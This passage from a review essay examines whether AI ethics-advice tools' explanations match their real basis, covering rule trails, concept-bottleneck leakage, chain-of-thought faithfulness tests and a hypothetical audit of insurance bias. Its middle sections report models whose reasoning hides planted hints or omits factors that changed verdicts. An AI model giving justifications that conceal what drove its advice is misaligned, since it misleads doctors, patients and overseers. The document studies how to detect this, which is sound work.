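This trail is faithful to the rule by construction, because the program prints the same comparisons it used to reach the advice. An evaluator can also run a direct counterfactual test on any checklist by changing one displayed item by hand, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the verdict changes as the trail implies.

The trail implies that only autonomy matters in the woman's case. If the benefit at stake drops to zero, the advice is still to accept her refusal. If her refusal no longer counts as fully autonomous, the autonomy difference falls from +3 to +2 and the advice changes to trying again.

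In that altered case, trying again meets both the harm clause and the benefit clause. Removing only the harm or only the benefit would leave the advice unchanged, so the test also has to change items in pairs. A program that printed only the first matching clause it found would omit another reason that was sufficient by itself.

### What the trail leaves out

The trail starts from the ratings, which are as subjective as the answers in METHAD's form and contain most of the moral judgement in this case. Anderson and colleagues count a decision as fully autonomous only if it rests on sufficient understanding and is free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain, medication or irrational fear. Members of the woman's congregation may be sitting by her bed, and doctors could disagree about whether that puts pressure on her. If one gave her +2 and another +1, the program would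 give them opposite advice with equally clear trails. Each trail would record the doctor's judgement about whether her refusal is fully autonomous only as a number, without the reasons for it.

Anderson and colleagues describe an interface that would ask questions about each duty and work out the ratings from the answers. As with METHAD, the display would need to include those answers, and someone would still have to judge what counts as pressure.

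The trail also doesn't show where the bounds came from. The low-stakes clause requires an autonomy difference of at least −1, but in both cases that needed the clause, the difference is +2. Any bound from −1 to +2 would give the same advice in all 18 cases, so −1 has no moral significance. Anderson and colleagues concede that such extensions beyond the training cases can be "somewhat speculative", and that other sets of clauses would also fit the cases.

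The choice of cases even determines which duties appear in the trail. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a successor that starts with no duties and builds a list of them in dialogue with an ethicist. If two cases have identical ratings but opposite answers, the program detects the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to change an answer, add a feature or widen the scale.

Their workshop paper gives the example of a system that reminds patients to take medication and can notify an overseer. If the drug offers only a small benefit and the patient declines it, the system should not notify anyone. The user then enters a case in which the patient does not respond at all, and the system should notify the overseer. The two cases had the same ratings until the user added a feature for the lack of interaction. A program trained only on the earlier cases would not have notified anyone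 about the unresponsive patient, and would have displayed respect for autonomy as the reason. That trail would have accurately shown how the program reached its decision, even if the patient was unconscious.

GenEth can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it, which makes up for some of this. A doctor given the advice about the transfusion could see that it rests on an analogy with the case of the man who refused the antibiotic, and could ask whether the analogy holds.

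Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules by asking five ethicists 28 questions each across four domains, and 123 of the 140 answers matched the rules. About 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the rules every time. Without that ethicist, 95 of 112 answers matched, or 85%. Most of the disagreement was over MedEthEx's question of whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment. These results bear only on whether the rules are right, since the trails show the real basis of a decision even when the rules are wrong.

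### Simple rules fitted to a complex model

Developers can also add a rule trail to a model that doesn't use rules. They run the model on many cases, fit a short rule set to its outputs, and show each user the rule that applies. The rule set is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one. Its imitation error is the share of cases in which the two disagree.

MedEthEx's rule is small enough to calculate such an error exactly. The summary "accept fully autonomous refusals and try again with all others" would match the rule's advice in 16 of the 18 cases, an imitation error of 11%. Both errors concern patients whose refusal is not fully autonomous and who have little to lose, like the man with the virus. The summary is wrong for every such patient, but an average over all cases would not show this.

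A surrogate can also match a model's advice without reflecting the basis for it. In a hypothetical example, a model advises against treating anyone over 70. Of 100 past patients, 40 are over 70, and 38 of those have signed a directive refusing treatment, as have two of the 60 younger patients. The surrogate rule "do not treat patients with a directive" leaves out age but still matches the model in 96% of cases. It disagrees only about the two older patients without a directive and the two younger ones with one.

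The item-changing test shows that this surrogate does not reflect the complex model's reasoning, provided that the tester changes the data that go into the model. If the tester deletes the directive from a 75-year-old's record, the model still advises against treatment, although its advice should change according to the displayed rule. Changing only the surrogate's input would not reveal the mismatch, because the surrogate always follows its own rules.

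Anderson and Anderson considered support vector machines, a type of statistical classifier, almost useless for explanation. They also pointed out that rules extracted from these models may overlap or fail to cover some cases. A user could therefore get two conflicting reasons for the same advice, or no reason at all.

### Checklist items that carry other information

A concept bottleneck model uses a checklist as an intermediate step. One part of the model predicts named items from raw data, and another part makes the decision from those items. A bird classifier, for example, might predict "has red wing" and "has hooked beak" from a photograph and use them to name the species. An ethics tool built this way could fill in a checklist from a patient's notes and base its decision on the checklist. If a doctor corrected a wrong item, the decision would update.

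This can be less faithful than MedEthEx's trail, even though it looks equally faithful, because the items usually have graded values such as 0.85, and those values can carry information unrelated to the item's name. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the item "young" because the team helps it predict the label "male". According to the paper, such leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly harm the model's performance.

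Leakage could make an ethics tool discriminate without the checklist showing it. Suppose the verdicts in the training data favoured younger patients, and the checklist has no line for age. The model can match those verdicts better by encoding age in another item. It might give "patient knows the likely consequences" a value of 0.95 for informed patients under 70 and 0.85 for informed patients over 70, and recommend a treatment that the patient wants only if the value exceeds 0.9. The display rounds both values to "yes". If the 71-year-old woman had consented to the transfusion, the tool would advise against it, but would recommend it for a consenting 30-year-old with an identical checklist.

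One can test for this by changing the value from 0.85 to exactly 1. The line reads "yes" for both values, so the advice should stay the same if it is based on what the line shows, but it switches to transfusion.

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible with the true item values. If the true items allow at most 80% and the model reaches 88%, the leakage is 8 percentage points. The paper excludes models with a deliberate side channel, which can legitimately exceed the limit.

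*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses a version of the item-changing test. It replaces all the predicted items with their true values and measures how far the model's accuracy falls below that of a deciding part trained on true items. If the invented model's accuracy dropped to 65% after this replacement and the deciding part trained on true items reached 80%, the gap would be 15 percentage points. According to the paper, a large gap always indicates leakage, but a small gap does not rule it out. In the transfusion example, the problem would barely show up in a test set with few patients over 70.

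Other measures compare the information in the predicted items with the information in the true ones. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested one mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on which classifier they used to estimate the information. A single leakage figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was estimated. None of these papers is about moral advice, and they give no estimate of how much an ethics checklist would leak.

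### When a correction makes the advice worse

Some developers allow leakage deliberately. If the named items don't cover everything relevant to the decision, a model that decides strictly from them will be less accurate, so developers may add an unnamed channel for the remaining information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that such leakage can be harmless. Several leaky designs respond to corrections at least as well as the models in its comparison. This defence holds only if a correction does not erase the additional information and the information about each item stays mostly in that item.

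Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that conditions of this kind are not enough. They construct examples in which the model gets an item wrong with a small probability. If that probability is 1%, the unnamed channel lacks only about 0.08 bits of the relevant information, yet correcting the item can increase the expected squared error by an arbitrarily large amount. A score between 0 and 1 would limit the error, but a correction could still push the score across the threshold.

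A simplified ethics tool can show how this happens. Suppose it multiplies the benefit of a transfusion by 2, adds the value of an unnamed channel, and subtracts 1.8 if the patient refuses. It advises transfusion if the sum is positive. For a woman who refuses, the true benefit is 0.9, but the tool displays 0.4 and the unnamed channel adds 0.5 to compensate. The sum is 0.8 + 0.5 − 1.8 = −0.5, so the tool advises against transfusion. A doctor notices that the displayed benefit is too low and corrects it to 0.9. The channel still adds 0.5, so the sum rises to +0.5. Although the correction was accurate, the tool now advises transfusing her against her will.

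Users will rarely correct every item, and Verghese and colleagues found that training a model to perform well after a full correction does not reliably prevent partial corrections from making its results worse. This harm was also associated with incomplete sets of items. Ethics checklists are almost certainly incomplete, so they would probably have the same problem. Adding a training penalty for harmful corrections substantially reduced the harm while preserving accuracy.

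Researchers in this field call leakage benign if the model stays accurate and corrections improve its output. That standard is good enough for a bird classifier, but benign leakage may still be unacceptable in an ethics tool. The tool could meet the standard and still take the patient's age into account without listing it, and its display would then be unfaithful however well the tool responded to corrections.

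### A language model that fills in its own checklist

A chatbot given the woman's notes can return a completed checklist and a verdict in one reply. Even if it writes the checklist first, it still has the full notes when it reaches the verdict and can use anything in them, including her age and religion.

The tester can edit one line of the checklist, for example by changing "patient can decide for herself" from yes to no, and let the model continue from there to a new verdict. Each version needs several runs because the output can vary by chance. If the verdict never changes, the line probably had little influence. However, the notes still describe a lucid woman, so the model may be relying on them instead of the edited line. In that case too, the verdict doesn't depend on the checklist in the way the layout suggests.

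Splitting the task removes the ambiguity: the language model fills in the checklist, and a fixed rule makes the decision using only the checklist. If every item is a yes or no, the model can't encode the patient's age in decimals. Bias can still affect the answers, since the model might mark more older patients as unable to understand the consequences, but that error would at least be visible on the screen. Free-text justifications need other tests because they have no fixed list of items to edit.

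### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use inherently interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow, for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black-box models. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, and that any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which. She also disputed that interpretable models are usually less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful variables.

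Meier and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this would work in medical ethics. They considered rule-based methods like MedEthEx's for METHAD but decided against them, because such methods treat statements as either true or false, while ethical case discussions require more nuance. They also expected the many interacting factors to produce a very long list of convoluted rules. The first objection seems overstated, since MedEthEx rates duties by degree. The second is more serious, because MedEthEx needs four clauses for 18 cases of a single type, and a rule for all of clinical ethics might need hundreds. The trail would still reflect the real basis of each decision, but few doctors would read enough of the rule to judge it.

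Leakage is a different problem, because a model can look interpretable by design and still base its decisions on something other than what it displays. Rudin could fairly answer that a model with leaky items is not interpretable in her sense, but a hospital buying such a tool would still need the item-changing test to find out whether its items leak.

A small gain in accuracy, the usual defence of black boxes, is a poor reason to give up a rule that people can inspect and dispute, because accuracy in ethics only means agreement with some committee or textbook. Rudin's argument therefore seems right for the step from ratings to advice. It is harder to apply to the earlier step of turning patients' stories into ratings, because no short rule can decide from a page of prose notes whether a frightened woman who has lost a lot of blood is making a fully autonomous decision.

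## Testing whether a language model's justification matches its computation

A language model has no short list of weights or clauses to compare with its justification, so researchers test the match by experiment. They change something and see what happens to the verdict and the justification. Most of these experiments use exam questions, logic puzzles or tables of data. The test designs can be applied to ethics tools fairly easily, but the measured rates may differ.

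### How the text and the verdict arise

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it runs a long series of calculations on all the text so far, both the user's and its own. The intermediate results are long lists of numbers called activations. The model then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process.

When a model writes a chain of thought about the woman who refuses a transfusion, that text becomes part of the input for the verdict. A sentence such as "she understands that she may die" can make "do not transfuse" more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) describes two ways to obtain a chain of thought. A user can ask for it, for instance by adding "Let's think step by step", or a developer can train the model to reason before every answer. Models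 trained this way, known as reasoning models, produce a reasoning trace and then a final answer, which may contain its own explanation. A hospital's software might show the doctor only the final answer.

A chain of thought can come before the verdict without causing it. The notes remain part of the input, as they do when the model fills in a checklist itself, so the woman's age can influence the verdict even if the chain never mentions it. The verdict may also have been determined before the model wrote anything. A post-hoc explanation can still report the causes correctly, because the model writes it from the same notes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) accept both possibilities in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and claim only that reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful if it affects the answer.

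Ordinary training doesn't guarantee an accurate report in either case, because developers reward correct answers and responses that people like, and the people who rate the responses can't see the computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found that it combined a rough lookup ("something near 36" plus "something near 60") with more exact calculation. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described a different procedure.

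### Planted hints

In the most common test, the tester records the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asks the question again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the answer switches to D, the hint probably caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The result is the share of switched answers for which it does. For an ethics tool, the hint could be "The head of department favours transfusion".

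Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early version of this test in 2023, on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one experiment, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose the option in that position for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains of thought never mentioned the pattern, and when the pattern led to a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

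Neither model had special training in reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint to test two models that did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers it had changed, and DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download, in 39%. These figures come from Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who repeated the test on R1 and 11 other downloadable models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also tested R1, so there are four results for one model:

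| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Questions and hints | Switched answers with the hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Exam questions, six kinds of hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Exam questions, cues such as a professor's opinion | 59% |
| Young | Exam questions, six more explicit hints | 75% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Logic puzzles, a "dev note" with the answer | 97% (30 of 31) |

Young attributes his higher figure to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The 97% is based on only 31 answers, because R1 rarely followed the hint. A statement such as "R1 is 39% faithful" therefore means little without a description of the test.

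Cornish and Rogers also counted acknowledgements when the model did not switch its answer, which most researchers leave out. They gave R1 445 puzzles about the order of objects and added a note that the correct answer was A. The note was false in 299 puzzles, and the model mentioned it in 283 of those (94.6%). In the 146 puzzles where the note was true, the model mentioned it in only two (1.4%). If an ethics tool behaved the same way, its justification would mention the head of department's opinion when the case notes contradicted it and leave it out when they supported it.

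The helpful notes may have contributed to R1's answers even though it solved all but one of the puzzles without any hint. The note and the clues may each have been sufficient, like the woman's spoken refusal and her signed directive, in which case removing the note would not show whether R1 had used it. The notes do seem to have had some effect, because signs of rechecking, such as "double-check" or a search for other arrangements, appeared in about 62% of the chains without a hint, 45% with a helpful note and almost 100% with a harmful one. Cornish and Rogers caution that they measured only what R1 wrote, which may differ from what it computed.

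Across the 12 models, Young found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size. The rates also varied widely by type of hint. Models acknowledged hints about a leaked answer key 79% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 36% of the time. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, so these rates may not hold for newer ones.

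The results also depended on how acknowledgements were counted. For the professor hint, a classifier that counted any chain with a phrase such as "the professor said" found acknowledgements in 97% of the chains. Another classifier, which used a language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, found them in 54% of the same chains.

The most relevant result for displays is that Young, in a rough keyword count, found hint-related words in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero, so a doctor who saw only that model's final answers would not have learned of the hint.

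Models sometimes change their answers by chance. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, tests models only on questions they first answered correctly. It then suggests a wrong answer and offers no options to choose from, so the model is unlikely to give the suggested answer by accident.

The hint test can detect only planted influences. It also stops working when hints no longer change models' answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) consider this resistance to hints increasingly common among the strongest models. But models can reason unfaithfully even without a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used pairs of realistic questions with no planted bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 16.3% of the pairs unfaithfully, ChatGPT-4o 7.0% and R1 5.3%.

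### Changing a fact of the case

In a counterfactual test, the tester changes a fact of the case, such as the woman's age from 71 to 30, instead of planting a hint. Because the justification is free text, someone also has to judge whether it cites age as a factor.

The test can expose omissions and overstatements in the justification. If changing her age flips the verdict but the justification doesn't mention age, it omits part of the basis for the decision. If her refusal is described as decisive but the verdict stays the same when she consents, the justification probably overstates the importance of her refusal, unless another fact was enough by itself to produce the verdict.

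Mayne and colleagues point out two weaknesses in how researchers usually choose the changes. Changing one fact at a time misses combined effects, as when a tool counts age against a patient only if she also has dementia. Careless edits also produce cases that make no sense. If an edit lowers the woman's age to 30 but leaves her grandchildren in the notes, the model may react to the contradiction instead of the age.

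### Shortening or corrupting the chain of thought

Other tests keep the case the same and change the reasoning text to find out whether the verdict depends on it. Lanham and colleagues tried this in 2023 on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut off the chain of thought after each sentence and asked for an answer each time. If the answer after one sentence is the same as the answer after five, the last four probably made no difference.

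The chain of thought changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order when Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. They suspect that the model relied more on the reasoning text when it could not answer well without it. With no reasoning text, it answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly, but only 28% of the algebra problems.

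"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" also tested two less obvious ways a model's written reasoning could mislead. The extra text might simply give the model more room to calculate, whatever the words are, but replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning. The wording might contain a hidden code, but performance stayed about the same when a model paraphrased the text. In a separate comparison, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

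If this pattern holds in ethics, the chain of thought may affect the answer least in textbook cases. A model trained on many discussions of Jehovah's Witnesses and blood transfusions could answer "respect the refusal" with or without the four sentences of reasoning before it. Those sentences might still give the right reasons, so a failed test doesn't prove them false.

Passing does not prove faithfulness either, because a chain can influence the verdict and still leave out the patient's age. The model may also use only parts of the text. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions a 2023 experiment in which Gao changed a number in the middle of a worked calculation by up to three. According to the essay, some GPT models still gave the correct final answer. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem in text that nobody has altered. A model can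 miscalculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then continue with the correct value of 13 without mentioning the correction, so anyone who followed the written steps would get a different result.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

Mayne and colleagues hold that a good explanation should help a reader predict a tool's advice in other cases, and they test whether explanations do this. For example, if the explanation for a tool's advice is that a competent adult's refusal is binding, a reader should expect the same advice for a 30-year-old who refuses and different advice for a patient who has lost capacity.

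A second language model, the predictor, sees a case, the first model's answer, and a similar case that differs in one or two features. It predicts the first model's answer to the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

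If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 78% with them, the gain is 8 percentage points out of a possible 30, or 27%. Zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative value means they made the predictor less accurate.

The team tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave. Explanations helped for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain was smallest, at 6.0%, on the one set of moral dilemmas.

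Part of the shortfall is noise, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that for one model, Qwen3-32B, even a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so noise accounts for less than half of the gap to 100%.

The explanations helped the predictor, but most of the benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. Replacing each explanation with one that an unrelated model had written for the same answer reduced the normalised gain only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other four families. Every family showed a drop, so the models do seem to have some access to their own workings. But the unrelated model's explanations were nearly as useful, presumably because models tend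 to reach the same answer for similar reasons.

Averages also obscure some bad failures. The explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 7% of cases for the leading models and up to 15% for the smallest. An explanation can also predict a model's answers well without being faithful, as the surrogate rule about directives did for a model that decided by age.

### Intervening on activations

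The tests so far use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to its activations can also look for an influence that the text does not mention. One method, the logit lens, translates activations from the middle of the calculation into the words the model would produce if the calculation stopped there. Zaman and Srivastava used it on chains of thought that never mentioned a planted hint and found words related to the hint inside the model, often at the start of a new reasoning step.

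That shows only that information about the hint was present. To find out whether the model used it, a researcher has to change the activations. In activation patching, one of the methods Barez and colleagues recommend, the researcher runs the model on two versions of a case, for example with the patient aged 30 in the first and 71 in the second, and copies some of the activations from the first run into the second. If the second verdict changes to match the first, those activations carried the influence of age.

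Researchers can combine this kind of evidence with tests that corrupt the model's reasoning. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments that corrupt steps at different positions in a chain and track the model's internal states to find where the steps most influence the answer. The tasks involve bracket matching, logic and arithmetic, where it is clear what counts as a wrong step. That would be harder to define in an argument about autonomy.

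The main obstacle for most hospitals is access, because companies that offer a model only through a website or a paid API do not usually let customers see or change its activations. Even with access, researchers have to decide what to look for, and the activations that represent age may also represent frailty or retirement.

### Whether an omission is unfaithful

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought present them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI. They set three conditions for faithfulness: the reasoning must be sound, the conclusion must depend on it, and it must disclose everything relevant that influenced the answer. The first condition also covers whether the reasoning is right, which is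 a separate question from whether the display matches the basis of the decision. The other two are close to a test of that match.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the case against chains of thought relies too heavily on planted hints. A few sentences can't include every influence on a calculation with billions of numbers, so a chain of thought that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false. They don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

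Their evidence comes from applying other tests to chains that had failed the hint test. For the three small models in the main experiments, at least 80% of chains had failed it. In many settings, replacing these chains with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so the text had affected the answer in those cases. A second test altered the model to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For one model, at least half of the chains that this test could assess contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

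Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for the same question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this reached almost 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model can report the hint but often has no room for it. That reading seems generous, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of independent runs would already have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. Zaman and Srivastava answer that the rise cannot be mere luck, since the small models never mentioned hints hidden in formatting, however many chains were sampled. This does suggest that some hints are easier to report than others, but it doesn't help a doctor who reads only one justification.

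Zaman and Srivastava's best argument comes from swapping chains of thought between inputs. Suppose a tool advises on whether to offer a frail patient a major operation, and two versions of the case differ only in whether she is insured. When the tool gets the "insured" notes and the chain it wrote for them, the probability that it advises against the operation is 0.20. If the notes change to "uninsured" but the chain stays the same, the probability rises to 0.30, so the direct effect of insurance is 0.10. If the notes stay "insured" but the tool gets the chain it wrote for the uninsured version, the probability rises to 0.55, so the effect through the text is 0.35. Their experiments with the professor hint showed an effect through the text in all three small models, even though the text contained no mention of the hint.

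So these chains were not all post-hoc rationalisation, but a doctor would still be misled in the invented case. The chain for the uninsured patient might dwell on the risks of surgery, and everything it said about them might be true and might affect the verdict. But the doctor would not learn that the risks got so much attention because the patient had no insurance.

The two sides therefore disagree more about what to call the result than about the experiments. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain can be useful without matching the computation one to one, and Zaman and Srivastava agree that it is worth knowing whether a model reports a known influence, which the hint test measures. Zaman and Srivastava's own figures are weakened by the language model they used to detect mentions of the hint, which had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. However, their findings held when they repeated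 two of the tests on chains that contained no hint-related words.

The distinction between a false justification and an incomplete one is useful to a developer, because more space or better instructions might fix an incomplete one. It matters much less to a patient who wants to contest a decision, because a missing reason misleads her whether or not the rest of the justification is true.

### An audit of insurance status

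A hospital can run a counterfactual test without access to the model's internals. In a hypothetical audit, a hospital uses a language model to advise on major operations for frail patients. An auditor takes 200 past cases of insured patients and records the model's verdicts. She then changes "insured" to "uninsured", and nothing else, and reruns the cases. Thirty verdicts flip, and 6 of the 30 new justifications mention insurance.

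Some of the 30 might have flipped anyway, so she also reruns the original cases without changing anything. Twelve verdicts flip.

| | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flips when insurance changes | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| Flips when nothing changes | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| Flips beyond noise | 18 of 200 | 9% |
| Justifications that mention insurance, among all flips | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| The same, among flips beyond noise, if noise flips never mention insurance | 6 of 18 | 33% |

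The auditor can't tell which 18 flips were due to insurance, because the subtraction gives only a count. If there were exactly 18, the mention rate among them is at most 33%, which assumes all six mentions occurred in those flips. The rate is 20% if mentions are equally common in noise flips, and zero if all six occurred in noise flips.

The estimate of 18 flips beyond noise is also uncertain. If we treat the two sets of reruns as independent samples, a rough 95% interval runs from about 6 to about 30. If all six mentions belong to real flips, the mention rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. We can be much more confident that insurance affects the verdicts, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as 30 against 12 less than 1% of the time.

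The safeguards in the *CRoS* evaluation require questions with known correct answers, so they can't be used here. The direction of the flips can help separate real flips from noise instead. When the input is identical, flips from "operate" to "don't operate" should be about as common as the reverse, so the 12 noise flips should split roughly six and six. If 24 of the 30 flips went against the uninsured patient and six went in her favour, this would fit six noise flips in each direction plus 18 real flips against her. A better design would run both versions of each case ten times. If the model advises surgery in nine of ten runs with insurance and two of ten without, noise is an unlikely explanation.

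The auditor should also read the justifications for the 170 verdicts that did not flip. If 34 of those mention insurance, that rate is also 20%, and the six mentions may only reflect a habit of repeating the patient's details. She also has to decide what counts as a mention. A keyword search would count "Insurance played no part in this recommendation" in the model's favour, even though the sentence denies the influence.

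Taken at face value, the counts show that this tool gives some patients different advice because of their insurance status. In at least 12 of the estimated 18 real flips, the justification never mentions insurance status. The hospital would be right to stop using the tool for such decisions until someone explains the effect.

These results do not show that the reasons in those justifications were false or had no influence. They also do not show why insurance mattered. The model may have treated "uninsured" as a sign that the patient could not afford aftercare, which some committees would want to discuss, or it may have reproduced a prejudice from its training data. Insurance could also have influenced the model in some of the 170 other cases without changing its decision. The audit tests only insurance, so age, religion and postcode would need their own runs, both alone and in pairs.

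The mention rate is also a poor target for a developer. Zaman and Srivastava worry that tests of this kind encourage developers to train models to mention a factor rather than to report their reasoning accurately. A company could train its model to add a sentence about insurance to every justification, which would raise the rate to 100% while the same 30 verdicts still flipped.

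## What is known about language models' moral justifications

Most research on language models' moral reasoning compares the text a model writes with something else anyone can read, such as the model's choice or the reasons people give in the same case. Very little of it tests whether the text matches the model's computation. This makes it easy to confuse three separate complaints about a justification.

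Suppose a woman refuses a blood transfusion. If a model writes that a competent adult's refusal is binding and then advises transfusing her, its justification contradicts its advice, and an attentive doctor would notice. Suppose instead that the model advises respecting her refusal because forced treatment would frighten her, while the hospital's ethicists would appeal to her right to decide. The model's reason differs from theirs, but it may be what produced the advice. Now suppose the model cites her right to decide, as the ethicists would, but would have advised transfusing a 30-year-old who refused. This justification does not reflect how the model reached its advice, and nobody could tell by reading it.

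### High-minded reasons and the choices beside them

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a language model's justification doesn't fit its choice. They used Lawrence Kohlberg's scale from developmental psychology, which sorts moral reasoning into six stages by the kind of reason a person gives. People cite punishment or self-interest at stages 1 and 2, social expectations and rules at stages 3 and 4, and abstract principles such as universal rights at stages 5 and 6.

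The researchers gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug that his dying wife needs. They posed each dilemma in three ways: as a plain question, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned a stage to each of the more than 600 responses.

| Kohlberg stage | Model responses | Typical for people |
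|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 and 6 | 86% | about 20% |

The wording of the prompt made no significant difference, and even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, averaged 5.17. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism". In their view, developers reward answers that people approve of, so models learn the language of mature moral reasoning without any moral development.

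High scores on Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning can't establish that a model's stated reasons are fake. A class of philosophy students would also score well above the average adult, and nobody would conclude that their reasons were fake. Kasat and colleagues did not examine the models' activations, and they concede that only evidence from inside the models could confirm their hypothesis. They also concede that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train for, and that the judge models had the same kind of training. Three judge models gave similar average stages, from 5.35 to 5.47, but this does not show that they agreed about individual responses, and no people checked the scores.

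Some of the published figures conflict. One caption gives the divergence between individual models and the human distribution as about 0.20 to 0.76, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Another gives it as above 0.60 for every model, with a mean of 0.71. The published percentages for the six stages imply a divergence of about 0.36 for all responses pooled, although individual models can diverge more than the pool. In those percentages, 14% of responses fall below stage 5, but a chart of the same data shows such responses for only two models, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% of the total. High stages dominate in every version, so the main pattern probably holds, but the exact figures are unreliable.

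The finding about choices matters more for ethics tools. Stated reasons and choices were strongly associated across all models, but GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B often combined reasons from stages 5 and 6 with choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of stages 3 and 4. This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend either choice at any stage. One of the analyses counts breaking a rule as the principled choice. By that standard, a model that advises keeping a promise because people must be able to trust one another would look inconsistent, even though its reason supports its choice. So would a model that follows the law on consent in the transfusion case and cites the woman's dignity.

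Kasat and colleagues also conclude that the models are not reasoning about the particular problem, because the stages were similar across dilemmas. Their own data on the models' choices suggest otherwise, since the models nearly always broke the rule in the trolley, stolen-food and promise dilemmas but nearly always followed it in the one about a doctor telling the truth.

The stage scores do support the more modest conclusion that a doctor can't treat language about dignity and universal rights as a sign of careful reasoning if a model with 8 billion parameters uses it as readily as one many times larger.

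### The same answer on other grounds

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) compared models' reasons with people's in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. They selected 500 short items from ETHICS, a public set of moral questions, 100 from each of five types. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, as did seven models. For three of the five types, people and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

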